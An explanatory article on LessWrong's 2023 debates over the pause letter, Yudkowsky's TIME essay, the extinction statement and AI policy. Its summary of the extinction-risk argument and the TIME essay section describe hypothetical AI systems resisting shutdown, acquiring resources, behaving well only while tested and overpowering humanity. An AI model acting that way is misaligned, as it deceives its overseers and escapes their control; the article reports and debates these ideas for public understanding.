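# AI safety debates on LessWrong in 2023: the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME essay, the extinction statement and OpenAI's board

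## What was LessWrong in 2023, and what had its users said about slowing AI?

LessWrong is a public internet forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. In 2023 its users argued at length over four events that brought AI risk to wide public attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, wrote in TIME magazine that such training should halt worldwide. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many of the arguments users made about these events predated them.

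### The site and its users

The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote from November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, according to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work. He seeded LessWrong with his blog essays, arranged to be read in order, which regulars call the Sequences and treat as the site's core text. The forum declined after Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction around 2013, and a new team relaunched it in 2017.

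That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site whose posts all appear on LessWrong too. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal with figures up to 2024, Lightcone's head reported that activity on LessWrong had grown four- to fivefold since 2017 and that many measures peaked in 2023. The appeal also says the site has heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. That estimate comes from a group seeking donations, but safety researchers from two of those companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, did write and review posts on LessWrong, alongside software engineers and students.

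AI came to dominate LessWrong only in 2022. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by the site's team, no main topic accounted for more than 30 percent of posts during 2021. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while other topics held steady, until the front page was often almost entirely about AI. The team attributed the rise to several things happening at once. Yudkowsky published a despairing essay in April and, soon afterwards, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks.) Google presented PaLM, a language model, and OpenAI DALL-E 2, an image generator. Programmes that recruit people into alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend, had also begun to produce full-time researchers.

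Some users were unhappy with the amount of AI content. One commenter said there was so much that they read almost none of it. Another, with no technical training, had hidden the topic because it caused them severe anxiety. According to *LW Filter Tags*, in January 2023 the team began ranking posts on rationality and "world modeling" on the front page as if they had ten extra points. This did not reverse the trend toward AI, and by August 2026 LessWrong's topic index listed 20,017 posts under AI and 5,966 under rationality.

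### What the votes measure

Those points are karma, the score a post or comment gets from users' votes on whether it is worth reading. Since mid-2022, users have also been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. These agreement votes don't affect the comment's visibility or its writer's standing.

A comment can have a positive karma score and a negative agreement score. In the thread that announced the second vote, a comment by a critic of the change reached plus eight on karma and minus nine on agreement. This suggests that users thought the comment was worth having but wrong. The critic complained that this interpretation was guesswork, because the display did not show how many people had cast each kind of vote.

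Neither score shows how many people voted each way, because established users' votes count for more than newcomers' and anyone may cast a "strong" vote. One user in the same thread saw a comment at minus ten on agreement after a single vote. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, a discussion of the similar system on the EA Forum, notes that a higher agreement score may come from more people or from fewer people with more standing.

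LessWrong posts have no agreement vote. On 14 September 2026, LessWrong's index page *AI Development Pause* showed 275 points for the forum's copy of the TIME essay. That score is good evidence that users wanted others to read the essay, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them wanted a worldwide halt. Neither points nor agreement votes count people who read without voting.

### The basic case for extinction risk

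Most regular users in 2023 knew an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AGI, and if they succeed, their systems will probably not stop at the human level.
2. Developers do not write aims into such a system. They train it by trial and error until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet reliably read the resulting aims off its internal numbers. An "aim" in this sense requires no feelings: a chess program aims at checkmate because it picks moves that lead there.
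3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. Nearly any level of ability can go with nearly any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever its goal, a capable planner does better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off. The name for this is instrumental convergence. It puts the system in conflict with people, who control the switch and use the resources.
5. Safety tests may miss the problem, since a system that recognises a test has reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to.

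The conclusion is that people could permanently lose control of the world to such systems, and could die out. Yudkowsky thought this was very likely, partly because nobody would survive a first failure to try again.

Other users accepted parts of the argument but thought it was overconfident. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in his reply to the "List of Lethalities" that the first attempt to control a dangerously capable system has to work, but said researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand. In October 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published a long list of counterarguments in which she questioned, among other things, whether advanced AI would pursue goals in the sense the argument requires.

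The release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, sharpened the dispute about evidence. One commenter on the TIME essay noted that OpenAI described GPT-4 as better aligned than GPT-3, which is odd if capabilities are advancing much faster than alignment. Another answered that a system can seem aligned up to some level of power and change its behaviour beyond it. That answer is coherent, but if safe and unsafe systems would both behave well today, good behaviour is hardly evidence against the argument for danger, and users had to estimate the risk in other ways.

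### Slowing AI: the debate before March 2023

If alignment lags behind capability, more time would help, but for years the people most worried about AI put little effort into slowing its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, did not mention AI policy in its 2020 strategy update. In a discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down progress in computing, and that Earth was never going to do the same. "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination," he said, "we have a technical problem."

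By the following spring, Yudkowsky had also lost hope of solving the technical problem. In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment and should aim to fail with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling any small chance was worth one unit.

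Readers took it very differently. One commenter wrote that seeing such a post so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". Another decided to work on alignment after concluding that the experts had no plan. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes a later review by John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who said it would not surprise him if the post were the main reason most people who entered the field in the year after it appeared did so.

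Grant Demaree drew another lesson in the comments, writing that if Yudkowsky gave alignment a zero percent chance, then a serious attempt at policy had better than even odds. Yudkowsky told such optimists to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible. He considered this a much easier goal than stopping AGI, and said they would learn something if they succeeded and lose their optimism sooner if they failed.

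The challenge was fair, since governments had not managed even that. But it concerns how hard policy is, and Demaree was comparing policy with alignment research. Someone who thinks alignment research will almost certainly fail needs a further reason to prefer it to a policy campaign that will also probably fail. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022) made this argument to MIRI directly, saying that the institute could have kept working on alignment itself, where it had an advantage, and told everyone else to work on something different.

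"What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like", also from April 2022, proposed a concrete alternative, which was to persuade the leading AGI researchers to stop. One commenter warned that a researcher accused of hastening the apocalypse will walk away, and will then dismiss the next person who makes a better case. The commenter advised treating such researchers as future allies and winning them over gently.

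*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December, gave the fullest statement. It began from the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world and destroys humanity. One response is to build another machine that seizes control first and does no such harm. Another is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous they are. Grace thought the second response was basic and obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration.

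That is a modest claim, but its reception suggests that little of the discussion had gone that way. In a later review, Eli Tyre called the post "counter to the prevailing narrative at the time" and gave it some credit for changing that narrative. Another reviewer ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 but worried about the politics. Campaigners against AI would easily find allies among people with other complaints about the technology, the reviewer thought, and would find it hard to keep their own beliefs distinct from their allies'. Both the April post on containment and Grace's essay made the site's "best of 2022" list, which users choose in a yearly review of posts at least a year old.

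Yudkowsky's call in TIME for a halt therefore looked like a reversal, but he denied that it was one. He said in a later exchange on the forum that he had been arguing against people who expected policy to remove the danger, and that he was still not very optimistic about policy: "There is just nothing else left." His correspondent objected that Demaree had claimed only better than even odds, not that the danger would be gone.

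### Newcomers and new rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people came to LessWrong to talk about AI without having read anything else there. On 4 April 2023, within a week of the TIME essay, the moderator Raemon announced stricter rules in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023). Comments from new users would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need somewhere between one and ten karma points before they could vote.

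Draft guidance in the same thread set a higher standard for first posts about AI than for posts on most other subjects. It recommended that anyone whose post fell short do about 16 hours of background reading, think for four hours about a single sub-question, and then write again. The reading included the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the "List of Lethalities" and Christiano's reply. The guidance also described a wave of newcomers, especially since the TIME essay, who called the regulars doomsday cultists. It described this as a fairly reasonable first impression, but said that these people were saying nothing new and would have to engage with the arguments if they wanted to stay.

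Raemon acknowledged "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and a risk of groupthink. The team planned to display rejected posts publicly, with reasons, so that anyone could check its decisions. One user asked the moderators to distinguish challenging a basic assumption, which the site should welcome, from repeating a point such as "we can just unplug it", which users had already spent hundreds of hours rebutting. The draft had conflated the two.

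When the full text of the TIME essay was posted on 8 April, a moderator added a note applying the policy to it. Users could dispute under the post whether a high risk of catastrophe called for this particular government response. Doubts about whether AI was dangerous at all belonged in a separate open thread for beginners' questions. The moderator treated objections to Yudkowsky's level of confidence as an intermediate case, and asked critics to give their own estimate of the risk and engage with the usual arguments for a higher one.

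One user worried that the site would now take disagreement with Yudkowsky for ignorance of the Sequences. Another replied that disagreeing with some claims in them does indicate misunderstanding, since a few are theorems. The first user answered that they disputed Yudkowsky's interpretation of one of those theorems, Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, and that people were treating his interpretation as the theorem itself. The moderators had a practical reason for the rule, since a thread that restarts from the beginning every day makes no progress. But because of the rule, the danger was largely assumed in the discussion under the TIME essay, so the scarcity of outright sceptics there is weak evidence about what readers in general believed.

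### What the 2023 survey adds

A volunteer ran an unofficial survey of the community from December 2023 to the start of January 2024 and received 558 responses; *2022 Survey Results* had reported 186. About 42 percent of those who answered the question on how they used the site had never posted or commented, so the survey included people who do not appear in the threads. The median respondent was 29, half lived in the United States, and 16 percent worked or studied in AI. Only 38 percent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the texts whose principles the moderators expected participants to have absorbed.

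The survey's published results contain no estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and nothing on whether to pause or slow AI. The nearest question asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a disaster, from any cause, that killed more than 90 percent of people. The median answer was 65 percent, which implies a 35 percent chance of disaster. But several respondents pointed out that the question's heading, "Global catastrophic risk", suggested the opposite probability. Anyone who went by the heading would have given the chance of a disaster instead of the chance of avoiding one.

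The median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030, and half of the answers fell between 2026 and 2035. The silent readers therefore probably included many who expected powerful AI soon, though the survey doesn't show how many of them wanted anyone to stop it. Respondents also rated whether the site's turn towards AI alignment had been good for the world, on a scale from 1 to 10. Sixty percent gave a 7 or higher and 20 percent a 4 or lower.

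### The four events of 2023

- **29 March:** the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asks all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, becomes widely known. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, shares the text for discussion the same day.
- **29 March:** TIME publishes Yudkowsky's essay. The full text appears on LessWrong on 8 April.
- **30 May:** the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
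- **17 to 22 November:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns as chief executive five days later.

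## Why did users criticise the pause letter and welcome the extinction statement?

Two non-profits worried about the same danger published the pause letter and the extinction statement two months apart. Many LessWrong users who shared that worry declined to sign the letter but celebrated the statement, mostly because signing the letter meant endorsing more.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter, about 600 words long, called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work on AI could continue. The letter also called for new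 regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The pause letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, but his MIRI colleague Nate Soares signed it as a step in the right direction.

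### The objections in the thread

The institute at first let people add names to the public list without checking them. One entry was for Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China", and another was for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. A commenter who had helped run an earlier petition said its two organisers had read every name before adding it, and estimated that checking emails would delay prominent signatories by 6 to 48 hours. Others replied that the institute had individually verified the names at the top. The institute soon stopped displaying new names until its checks caught up, but LeCun had already heard that he was on the list. In the EA Forum thread that Stein-Perlman opened the same day, one user wondered whether someone had broken the embargo and forced the institute to publish before it was ready.

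Unlike the mistake, the letter's promise of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" had a bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. One commenter did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove future AI safe to that standard, and asked whether the letter's writers would "also like the moon on a stick". The commenter then imagined that the companies paused, agreed on some protocols and announced that these met the standard. A signatory who objected that no such protocols exist would have to explain why they had signed a letter saying that experts could find them within six months.

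Another user pointed to the words "at least", which let the pause continue until someone has a working protocol. The critic admitted misreading the letter. On this reading the pause has no fixed deadline, but the letter does not say who would decide that it could end.

Users who wanted AI sooner disliked the same phrase for the opposite reason. One expected advocates of a pause to remain unconvinced after six months and to keep asking for six more. This user argued that the only way to find out whether a safety strategy works is to build the system. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes commentaries on AI news, supported the letter but thought its burden of proof was close to a ban in practice. He thought it was reasonable to want a ban, and that people who wanted one should say so.

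The commenter who had objected to the protocols also distrusted the call for government action. They preferred competent leaders to elected ones. They thought one could, at least in principle, argue with the people who run AI companies, whereas often nobody in a government bureaucracy has the power to do anything differently. Their main example was the official response to Covid. After sleeping on the decision, they still didn't sign. One user in Stein-Perlman's EA Forum thread was much more sympathetic to government than the LessWrong commenters, and suggested that this might reflect a difference between British and American attitudes. That user doubted that things would go well with neither the letter nor government action.

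Mowshowitz answered this kind of complaint by saying that the letter did not call for a law. He argued that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, and that they could agree not to. That describes the letter's first request fairly, but the letter also asked for a government moratorium if the labs did not pause, as the distrustful commenter had correctly understood.

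### OpenAI's lead and the competition with China

Other objections concerned race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to keep up. One commenter argued that OpenAI's clear lead was the safest arrangement available because it gave the company room to slow down later. A pause, the commenter said, would use up six months of that lead and might leave several companies about equally advanced. The commenter added that OpenAI at least acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity's existence and had a plan for safety research, and did not think the same was true of Meta or the Chinese company Baidu.

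The evidence for the lead was indirect. Google's new chatbot, Bard, was weaker than the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4. The commenter also counted departures and found that six of the 22 people who wrote a DeepMind paper on language models had left within a year, four of them for OpenAI. Others replied that Google's publications described at least two models better than the one behind Bard, and that labs usually keep quiet about a model until it is ready to show.

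The commenter agreed that joint safety work would be valuable if the labs put a large share of their resources into it. But the letter didn't specify how much they should commit, so OpenAI's rivals could assign a couple of teams to the work and otherwise carry on as before, while only OpenAI would really have to stop.

Mowshowitz thought a six-month pause would barely affect the lead. OpenAI could keep gathering data, fine-tuning its models and adding plug-ins, and then train a better GPT-5 afterwards. If a pause that short did reduce the lead, he wrote, the lead wasn't worth much. This is a strong reply to anyone who was relying on the lead to make AI safe, because the lead limits how long a company can spend on safety, but it is weaker against someone who wanted to save those months for a model more dangerous than GPT-5.

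Other users made the same argument about countries. Several were certain that China and Russia would ignore a pause, and one pointed out that sanctions and diplomacy had not stopped Russia's war in Ukraine. A user who disagreed said that the Chinese government cared more about social stability than about technology, and that it would want time to prepare for chatbots, just as it had needed years to build its internet censorship system. Users also disagreed about how far behind Chinese labs were. One thought the labs could not catch up in six months, while another considered a group at Tsinghua University among the most impressive in the world at training large models.

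In the EA Forum thread, Geoffrey Miller rejected the premise that the United States was the responsible actor in such a race. He said Americans had built the atomic bomb for fear of Germany and the hydrogen bomb for fear of the Soviet Union, when neither rival was anywhere close. The second example is weak, since the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. Miller also argued, independently of this history, that American companies were imposing a risk on the 96 percent of humanity who live elsewhere and had no say in it.

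### Would a pause move effort into research?

One commenter expected dangerous AGI to arrive eventually and wanted to delay it, but would not sign the pause letter. They thought progress towards AGI depended mostly on research at the time, and that scaling up known methods would become decisive only later. They argued that labs denied more computing power would look for ways to get more out of what they had, so a limit on scaling would push people into the research that brings AGI closer. The commenter was not confident about this, thought the letter might do some good as practice or as a message, and did not blame anyone who signed.

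Mowshowitz chose training as the thing to limit because outsiders have some hope of controlling it, since training a very large model takes a lot of time, money, expertise and specialised equipment. They have very little hope of controlling what people do with a finished model. This does not show that researchers would stop making progress during a pause. Whether the pause would delay AGI depended on how much of the progress came from scale, and nobody in the thread had evidence that could settle this.

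### Mixed dangers and mixed motives

The letter contained four questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. One commenter said that these were very different concerns, mostly about how people use AI systems rather than about training them, and that together they diluted the message. Another asked which of these things GPT-5 would do and found no answer in the letter. This commenter also noticed that the letter cited both writing on existential risk and the "stochastic parrots" paper, although the first concern was that models would be too clever and the second that they were stupid.

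Defenders thought the letter's mixture of present harms and longer-term risks would reach more people and widen the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed. Mowshowitz believed the mixture was deliberate, because a pause was the only readily available move that would prepare for both kinds of danger. He still regretted it, and collected evidence that it had failed to win over its intended audience. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, attacked the institute for its interest in the very long term. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, complained that the letter raised speculative risks and ignored the versions of each problem that were already hurting people. These two reactions do not show how the general public took the letter, but the institute had included the present harms for readers like Bender and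 Narayanan.

A few users suspected the signatories' motives. One wrote that most of them had simply lost to OpenAI in the market. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, was the obvious target. In the EA Forum thread, Will Aldred, who had signed the letter, shared press reports that Musk had incorporated an AI company on 9 March, less than three weeks before the letter. Aldred thought rivalry with OpenAI explained only about 20 percent of why the letter existed. Musk's plans are a reason to doubt his sincerity, but they don't explain why academics such as Russell signed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he had signed to alert the public to an acceleration he had not expected.

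### The case for the letter

Esben Kran wrote the most systematic defence of the letter in the LessWrong thread, answering the objections one at a time. Kran said that work on several of the letter's proposals had already begun, including the European Union's AI Act and research on auditing and watermarks. Kran also argued that nobody should want humanity's future to depend on one company's management, however well-intentioned. Some users worried that the letter would antagonise the researchers who build these systems, but Kran replied that most of the researchers they had spoken to at OpenAI and DeepMind already thought alignment very important. Kran saw the letter's main benefit as giving scientists, politicians and journalists a public expert position against building ever larger models that they could cite.

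Mowshowitz valued the pause almost entirely as practice. He compared it with the tests an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had run to see whether GPT-4 might be dangerous. The group had tested a weaker version than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI gave the model plug-ins less than two weeks after the release. He thought the tests could hardly have protected anyone from GPT-4 but were practice for later tests that would matter. Similarly, labs that had once agreed to stop would have shown each other that agreement was possible.

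Other users feared that the letter came too early. If people raised the alarm now and nothing happened for five years, one wrote, the public would call it hysteria, and nobody could raise it again when the danger was close. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who waits until it is clearly not too early to coordinate has waited too long. He did not expect the labs to pause, and they did not, so the letter never gave them the practice at coordinating that he had in mind.

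One commenter under Mowshowitz's post had seen "the 'kitchen side' of the letter effort" and had urged it along. They hoped to create common knowledge that a great many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4, so that those people would know others shared their fear. The letter did better on that measure. BBC Radio 4 led its evening news with it, and the commenter expected 100,000 signatures. One of the early critics, who had called the letter rushed and alarmist, came to think that it made little sense to read it literally. They saw it as an attempt to show that a range of people wanted slower progress, and thought it did "an okay job at that".

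If the pause letter was meant to show concern, most of its 600 words were unnecessary. Several people who declined to sign said they would have liked a pause, or would have signed something narrower.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. None of the three chief executives had signed the pause letter.

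About 350 people had signed the extinction statement at publication, including writers of standard AI textbooks, professors at Chinese universities, and philosophers such as David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that no Meta executives had signed. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that LeCun was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not signed.

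Users thought the extinction statement attracted its signatories by making only one claim, since every further claim in a joint text gives somebody a reason not to sign. A commenter who had run an earlier petition asking a newspaper not to reveal a blogger's name said it had attracted prominent people because it made only that request and took no position on the newspaper or the blogger in general. Under *Statement on AI Extinction*, an EA Forum user who had signed the pause letter said that the organisers could verify names faster because they had concentrated on public figures, and that discussion would stay on topic because the text made one simple claim.

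| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if labs do not comply | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Signatories | Anyone could sign; prominent names included Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak | Experts and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
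| Verification | Many names appeared before anyone had checked them | Names appeared only after checks, and slowly |

The statement also required much less of its signatories. Altman could sign it and continue training models. His signature was good evidence that he was willing to call the risk serious in public, but no evidence that he would accept any particular limit on OpenAI.

Many LessWrong users saw a public admission of the risk as a major step in itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed creating common knowledge among its aims, and the commenter from the letter's "kitchen" had named the same aim. One user called the event historic, saying that people who had kept quiet for years, for fear of seeming crazy or seeming to take science fiction too seriously, could now point to the list of signatories, and that no signatory could later deny having said it. The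 user then added a correction, saying that signatories could still back out or play down their part.

### Doubts about the statement

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the extinction statement, soon posted something like a retraction on his blog, according to a LessWrong commenter. He said he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". If he could overlook the main word in a 22-word sentence, other signatories may also have had different things in mind when they signed.

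Another commenter asked what those things were. The public discussion they had seen was about deepfakes, autonomous weapons, designer pathogens, algorithmic bias and people left with nothing to do. Nobody seemed to be talking about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI kills people because it has other uses for their atoms. The commenter suggested asking the signatories to put a probability on each of a list of specific risks. A third user thought the sentence stopped just short of an admission that extinction was reasonably likely. That user also objected to the comparison with nuclear war, arguing that it could not kill everyone and so left survivors a second chance.

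These complaints identify a drawback of the statement's brevity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent could both sign in good faith. The list of signatories shows that many eminent people thought the risk deserved attention, but not how large they thought it was or what they expected to cause it.

Some complaints were practical. A user named Jan said the organisers had added no new names since at least a day before the announcement, so people whom supporters had persuaded to sign could not find themselves on the list. Jan said academics needed to know who at their own university had signed, because few of them would end up collaborating with Hinton. Jan was annoyed that people worried about existential risk had, for the second time, run a petition without being able to handle signatures properly. Someone helping the organisers replied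 that new names had appeared since the launch and that a team was checking the rest. After the false LeCun and Xi signatures on the pause letter, adding names slowly was probably better than adding them unchecked.

One commenter found it "nuts" that anyone should have to celebrate such an obvious statement becoming acceptable, and asked how people could build a superintelligence safely if other important truths were still unsayable. Their examples included the need to solve ageing. The commenter explained that if people expected to live much longer, they would lose less from a delay to AI, and fewer of them would want to rush.

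### Later judgements and the 2025 statement

In a LessWrong retrospective, a signatory of the extinction statement called it "the most important statement on AI risk to date". The signatory wrote that ChatGPT had made it respectable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for saying that AI could end humanity. The signatory still put the statement's full text on a slide in almost every talk to charities, businesses and government officials. A signatory is unlikely to be a neutral judge of the statement's influence, but the slide is an example of how Kran had hoped people would use the pause letter.

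In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to combine a short text with a strong demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The biographical entry *Jaan Tallinn* records that Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had defended the pause letter on the BBC, signed all three texts.

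The 2025 statement avoids several faults that LessWrong users had found in the letter. It has no six-month limit and contains no promise that anyone will find adequate protocols, so a person who thinks safe superintelligence is impossible can sign it without contradiction. Its introduction still lists economic obsolescence and lost freedoms alongside extinction, but its demand concerns only superintelligence. It is also openly a ban, as Mowshowitz had wanted such proposals to be. People who distrust governments would have the same objection as before, because someone must enforce a ban, and the statement does not specify who would decide that a scientific consensus exists.

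## Should AI training be halted worldwide, and by force if necessary?

In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he respected everyone who had signed the pause letter, but that it asked for too little. He wanted states to halt AI training indefinitely and, as a last resort, to enforce the halt by bombing data centres. The proposal divided LessWrong users who agreed that AI might kill everyone.

### The essay's argument and demands

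The pause letter had warned about "human-competitive" AI, but Yudkowsky thought the danger would come from AI smarter than people, and that a lab might cross that threshold without noticing. He thought it was possible in principle to make such an AI care about people, but that nobody knew how. If it did not care, he expected humanity to lose a conflict with it as surely as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15. He also expected that the AI would not stay inside computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them.

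AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, and that there would be no second try. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. Many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. Yudkowsky concluded that the rest of humanity had to stop them all at the same time.

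He demanded:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same chips
- tracking of every GPU sold
- international agreements to keep training from moving abroad, and a willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement builds a cluster.

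Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt systems trained only on biology from the halt, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. He also wrote that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Yudkowsky described how an AI could kill everyone but said little about why it would. One commenter noticed that he mentioned neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence, and found it hard to blame readers for being unconvinced. Another thought he had left them out because jargon would put off ordinary readers.

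### The risk of nuclear war

Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. On 31 March he replied that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate.

Yudkowsky's reason for announcing this in advance was deterrence. Suppose Russia builds a cluster because it expects the allies to back down, but the allies believe the cluster might kill everyone, so they bomb it. That starts a war Russia could have avoided if it had known what the allies would do. Yudkowsky argued that the allies should state their intentions clearly even if they are wrong about the danger, because they will act on what they believe.

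Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The precedent is weak because Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, the UN Security Council condemned the strike, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his policy, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

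### Is enforcing a treaty a "call for violence"?

In the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter said Yudkowsky's passage about air strikes was not a call for violence, because clear treaties with credible enforcement tend to prevent wars. Another replied, "It is absolutely a call for violence," arguing that a country that never signed has broken no agreement, so bombing it only imposes the will of other states. A third user compared the proposal to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters had also called self-defence.

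One critic wrote that the essay could make the alignment community "look like fools", mainly because of its call for violence. They later retracted this, saying other commenters had persuaded them that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence.

Mowshowitz argued that a "call for violence" ordinarily means a call for unlawful attacks, starting a war or some other imminent violent act. He noted that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that a state is willing to shoot bank robbers in the hope that nobody will rob a bank. Critics had been telling people who feared AI that they would be assassinating researchers if they were sincere, and also that their words would get someone killed. He worried that if the same phrase covered both treaties and assassinations, people who opposed assassination could no longer say so clearly.

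A German commenter who had also spent time in Iran and South Africa rejected the distinction. A police shooting may be legal and even moral, they wrote, but the person shot is still dead, and people who confuse the legal with the moral end up tolerating horrors. The commenter did not want anyone to bomb data centres, but thought that anyone who wants such a treaty to work must support force if diplomacy fails. They therefore sympathised with Yudkowsky for saying so plainly. A user who downvoted the comment replied that Yudkowsky had made a point of acknowledging the violence. He had indeed added a note on 30 March saying that politics rests on force and inviting critics to argue that his treaty was not worth the harm it might do.

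Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation for the angry reactions in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023). He contrasted people who "decouple", considering a claim apart from its implications, with people who "contextualize", expecting the speaker to deal with the implications too. The forum's topic page *Decoupling vs Contextualizing* describes these habits as the ends of a spectrum. A philosopher can say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder without colleagues taking it as a proposal to murder old people. In politics, listeners often take "X is worse than Y" as support for causing Y to prevent X. Anyone who tells them that extinction is worse than nuclear war therefore has to add that they are not proposing a nuclear war.

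Users disagreed about whether Yudkowsky could have avoided the misreading. One said that many people cannot keep a complicated sentence in mind, so they substitute a simpler and crazier one. Another replied that five minutes' thought would have been enough to see that the sentences about nuclear risk needed rewriting, and called "run some risk" needlessly vague.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether supporters would also bomb an American data centre if China and Russia joined the treaty and the United States refused. Several said yes, and one compared it to attacking an American laboratory that was developing an unstoppable virus. These answers are consistent, but they show that "law enforcement" is a poor description of the proposal, because the country under attack may never have accepted the law. Another commenter, speaking for Chinese opinion, said China did not believe in "AI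 ruin" and would treat a treaty as an attempt to hold it back. Someone replied that nobody in the United States had cared three years earlier either.

### How certain did anyone need to be?

Yudkowsky called the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen". One user, who worked full-time on AI risk, objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying this without stating any uncertainty. The user applied the same standard to people who were certain that AI would be safe.

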